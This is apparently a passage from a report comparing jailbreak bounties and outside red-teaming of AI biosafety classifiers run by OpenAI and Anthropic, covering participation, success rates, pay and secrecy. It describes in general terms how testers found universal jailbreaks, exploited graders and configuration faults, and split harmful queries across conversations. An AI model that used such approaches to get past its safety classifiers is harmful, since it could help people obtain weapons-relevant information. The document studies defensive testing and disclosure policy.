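No results appear to have been published from any of the bio bounties. In its announcements, OpenAI does not say how many people it accepted, how many prompts they submitted, whether it gave any partial awards, whether anyone won a main prize, or what it fixed as a result. The closest it comes to a participation figure is its July note that past applicants need not reapply. No participant seems to have publicly reported a win, but the NDA might prevent a winner from doing so.

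Both 2025 system cards had cited the bounty, so the cards for later models would be a natural place for such results. In its account of safeguards, the GPT-5.6 card describes automated searches for jailbreaks and tests by private firms and the UK AI Security Institute, but doesn't mention the bio bounty. Neither does the section on jailbreak testing in the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI may still have fixed a problem that a bounty participant found and not said where the report came from.

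None of this rules out a winner. For the GPT-5.5 contest, there is weak evidence that nobody had won by 9 July. The April terms reserved the $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, and on 9 July, ten weeks into testing, OpenAI doubled that reward for the last 18 days. This would have been strange if someone had already claimed the only main prize, though OpenAI may have decided by then to pay for more than one jailbreak. The change doesn't show whether anyone won the 2025 contests or what happened after 9 July.

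Even if nobody claimed the prize, a universal jailbreak could still exist. The GPT-5.6 card says that some likely exist for any model, and that the aim is to make them take considerable time and effort to find. To judge whether OpenAI had achieved that, an outsider would need to know how many capable people tried and for how long. OpenAI could publish those numbers without revealing any prompts. Bugcrowd's pages for the security bounty and the Safety Bug Bounty already show how many reports have earned rewards and the average recent payout.

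## How the biosafety bounties compare with other outside testing

Jailbreak bounties run by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are the closest comparison to OpenAI's. Anthropic has published figures that OpenAI has not released for its contests, including how many people took part, how long they worked and how far they got. Other outsiders have tested OpenAI's biological safeguards on quite different terms, often with much more access than the bounty rules offer.

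### Anthropic's invited bounty of 2024

In summer 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet released, according to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. Like OpenAI a year later, it admitted people only by invitation. It ran the program through HackerOne, a rival of Bugcrowd.

The safeguard was a pair of classifiers, one checking what the user wrote and the other checking the model's answer as it appeared. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 took an active part. Participants had to find one jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automated grader scored it at least half as high as a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

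No participant succeeded. They submitted 113 reports, nine of which got more than six questions answered. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail instead of half, no report got more than five answered, and the best participant reached six by combining several jailbreaks. Four reports got the hardest question answered, while more than 30 got the easiest.

The prototype was also far too strict for a real product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Some of the best-scoring answers seem to have scored well more by exploiting the grader than by getting past the safeguard. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how it had deployed the classifiers. The classifiers had worked, but a real attacker could have exploited the same mistake.

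Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants worked 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid them $95,000, or roughly $20 an hour. They earned this without finding a universal jailbreak, because rewards rose with the number of questions they got the model to answer. Under OpenAI's rules, any payment for the same reports would have been at the company's discretion.

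### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a version of the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got at least one question answered and spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak. The company paid the four winners $55,000 in total and published their names.

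Members of the public succeeded within a week, after 183 selected people had failed over two months, but the public test was probably easier. It used a newer version of the classifiers, which refused far fewer harmless requests. It also had fewer questions, and a grader told entrants immediately whether an answer counted. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could patch a real product during an attack.

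If the challenge had closed after five days, Anthropic would have reported no winners. An unclaimed prize is therefore weaker evidence if people were still making progress when the contest ended.

### Anthropic's later campaigns

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered an invited group up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That program ended on 18 May, and four days later its participants moved to a new one for Claude Opus 4. The announcement contains no results, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on bounty campaigns against both models and a later one, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000.

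An attack counted as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In the table, a universal jailbreak is an attack that succeeded on all eight questions.

| Safeguard tested | Queries | Serious flaws | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
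| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| The same, with a first check inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Cunningham and colleagues note that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in the third system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The well-funded bounty had therefore missed this weakness, and readers know this only because Anthropic also disclosed the outside result.

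The fourth system had the lowest rate of serious flaws, but the difference from the third could easily be luck. At the third system's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal about 1.7 serious flaws on average. If flaws occur independently and at random, the chance of seeing one or none would be 48%.

Anthropic's current public bounty on HackerOne covers only conventional security flaws. Its rules, posted in May 2026, exclude jailbreaks, much as OpenAI's do, and Anthropic asks people to report them by email. Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne program for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It has proposed a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is, since the industry has no agreed one. Without a common standard, public claims of jailbreaks are hard to settle. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that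 it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### Testers with deeper access

The UK AI Security Institute had extensive inside knowledge of OpenAI's safeguards when it began testing them in May 2025, whereas OpenAI's published bounty rules don't promise participants any. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the institute safeguard prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy on biological misuse and the monitors' written reasoning. OpenAI also disabled bans for the institute's staff, so they could keep testing after attempts that might have gotten an ordinary user banned. The two teams met about once a week.

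In four rounds of testing, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven. By the end of the work on GPT-5, the institute had submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, and others exposed configuration faults that let dangerous content through without triggering moderation. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures would have been much harder for outsiders to find without this access.

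The institute also found that, toward the end of its testing, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the company would probably notice and eventually ban a real attacker who did this. The bio bounty rules require only that the finished prompt avoid moderation, so a researcher could win after setting off 200 flags or none. The number of flags matters a great deal to a safety argument that relies on bans.

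OpenAI used its Red Teaming Network, a standing group it set up in 2023, to look for a wider range of failures. Sixteen members with biosafety-relevant PhDs tested ChatGPT agent before its release. They sent OpenAI 110 submissions they considered unsafe and 69 they considered safe but wanted it to review. Sixteen of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each of those, OpenAI either patched the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it didn't publish how many fell into each group.

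These testers could submit several conversations together if the combined content was dangerous. Their testing could therefore cover attackers who collect harmful information piece by piece, whereas the main bounty prize requires one prompt that works on every question. The research organization FAR.AI also spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial weaknesses, each of which let an attacker past some layers of defense but not all. FAR.AI considered the agent more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the heavy reliance on monitoring the model's reasoning could be a single point of failure.

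None of these tests measured how much a novice would benefit. To measure this, OpenAI had a vendor recruit people with scientific training outside biology, who took quizzes about two dangerous biological agents. On one quiz they averaged 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it; on the other they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. The study was designed to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The participants also had no special skill at jailbreaks, and someone with a working jailbreak might do better.

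SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that switching off part of the defense can be useful. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and reported its first findings four days later. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, and published a summary and a full technical report on 2 December.

The gap in refusals that OpenAI fixed after this test appeared only when the biology classifiers were off, so a bounty participant using the normal product would not have seen it. SecureBio considered the gap important because a jailbreak could defeat the classifiers and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers. But its assessment focused on what the model could do and which requests it refused, so it does not replace having skilled attackers search for a way through the whole system.

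From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio tested versions of GPT-5.5 with biological filtering disabled, and it published its results on the model's dangerous capabilities. The bio bounty for the same model began later that month under an NDA that required participants to keep all their findings secret. OpenAI's different treatment of the two groups is partly reasonable, since a benchmark score is much less useful to an attacker than a working jailbreak.

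OpenAI has also held a contest with much more open rules. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download, and offered a $500,000 prize fund on the competition site Kaggle for finding new safety problems in it. It promised to publish a report and a dataset based on the confirmed findings. Openness was easier there because OpenAI could not monitor or ban people running the model on their own computers, so it had no such safeguards to protect.

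| Test | Who may take part | Access | Pay | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bio bounties | Vetted researchers | Product in scope | Up to $50,000 | None found |
| Anthropic's invited bounties | Vetted researchers | Some safeguards before release | Up to $35,000, with partial rewards | Participants or queries, and flaws |
| Anthropic's public challenge | Anyone | Public demo with instant grading | $55,000 in total | Hours, winners and general findings |
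| Red Teaming Network | Selected experts | Product before release | Paid for taking part | Totals from OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government staff | Prototypes and monitor reasoning | Not stated | Summary from OpenAI |
| SecureBio | Its own staff | Versions with safeguards off | Not stated | Its own report |
| gpt-oss contest | Public entrants | Downloadable model | $500,000 prize fund | Report and dataset promised |

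### The debate over secrecy

Few named experts appear to have commented publicly on the bio bounties. Katie Moussouris's 2023 criticism of nondisclosure was about OpenAI's security bounty. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, criticized Anthropic's 2024 bounty for seeking a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap (Willison, 2025).

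The objection applies mainly to how Anthropic summarized the result, because the company had paid for partial successes and published them. It applies more strongly to OpenAI's contests, which guarantee nothing for partial success.

The safeguards have received more public praise than the bounty. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran, a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI for its detailed system card and its use of outside red teamers. Teran also asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would detect real attackers. Results from the bio bounty could help answer the first question, but under the current terms only OpenAI can release them.

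There is a good case for keeping winning entries secret even after a patch, because variants could still work or the same approach might succeed against another company's model. OpenAI's bounty also has to test real biological risks, where a mistake in deciding what to release could be very harmful.

But these dangers come from prompts, answers and technical details, not from totals like those Anthropic released for its public challenge. A total such as "one winner after 3,700 hours" gives an attacker some encouragement but little practical help.

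The organizer can also make the test less hazardous. Sharma and colleagues used weapons-related questions whose answers would not be dangerous to disclose. This reduces the harm from a leak and makes it easier to let more people take part. However, a safeguard might treat these questions differently from the ones OpenAI worries about most, so the results may not apply to those.

### Pay, vetting and legal protection

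OpenAI's $50,000 prize is larger than the highest reward Cunningham and colleagues report, but it can still be a poor offer if the chance of winning is low. In their campaigns, the four universal jailbreaks of the oldest system took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one against its successor took 100 hours. Someone who spends 100 hours and has a 5% chance of winning $50,000 has expected earnings of $25 an hour, not much more than the average in Anthropic's 2024 program. A researcher who thinks the chance is 1% would expect $5 an hour.

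Partial rewards would reduce the risk of testers working for nothing. They can also attract people who collect easy payments without attempting a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic later lowered its rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions and raised its top rewards. OpenAI could keep most of the money for attacks that clear every question and still guarantee some payment for a new attack that clears, say, four of five.

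Vetting reduces the chance that OpenAI pays a malicious person to practice jailbreaking. It also determines who may test, because OpenAI prohibits ordinary users from bypassing its safety measures. A rejected researcher could lose their account for the same work that OpenAI pays accepted participants to do.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider system for reporting flaws in AI models. Developers would accept standardized reports on a broad range of problems and give good-faith researchers a legal safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules. The paper also calls for a way to share reports with everyone a flaw may affect, since other developers' systems can have the same weakness. Such a system would still need to restrict who sees a working biology jailbreak.

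Under the rules of its security bounty, Anthropic offers researchers a safe harbor and supports their right to publish once it has confirmed the flaw and agreed on timing. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organizations. These protections may not apply to jailbreaks, which the program excludes. Under OpenAI's bio bounty NDA, a participant who discovers that a jailbreak also works on another company's model could not warn that company without OpenAI's permission, unless the full terms contain an exception.
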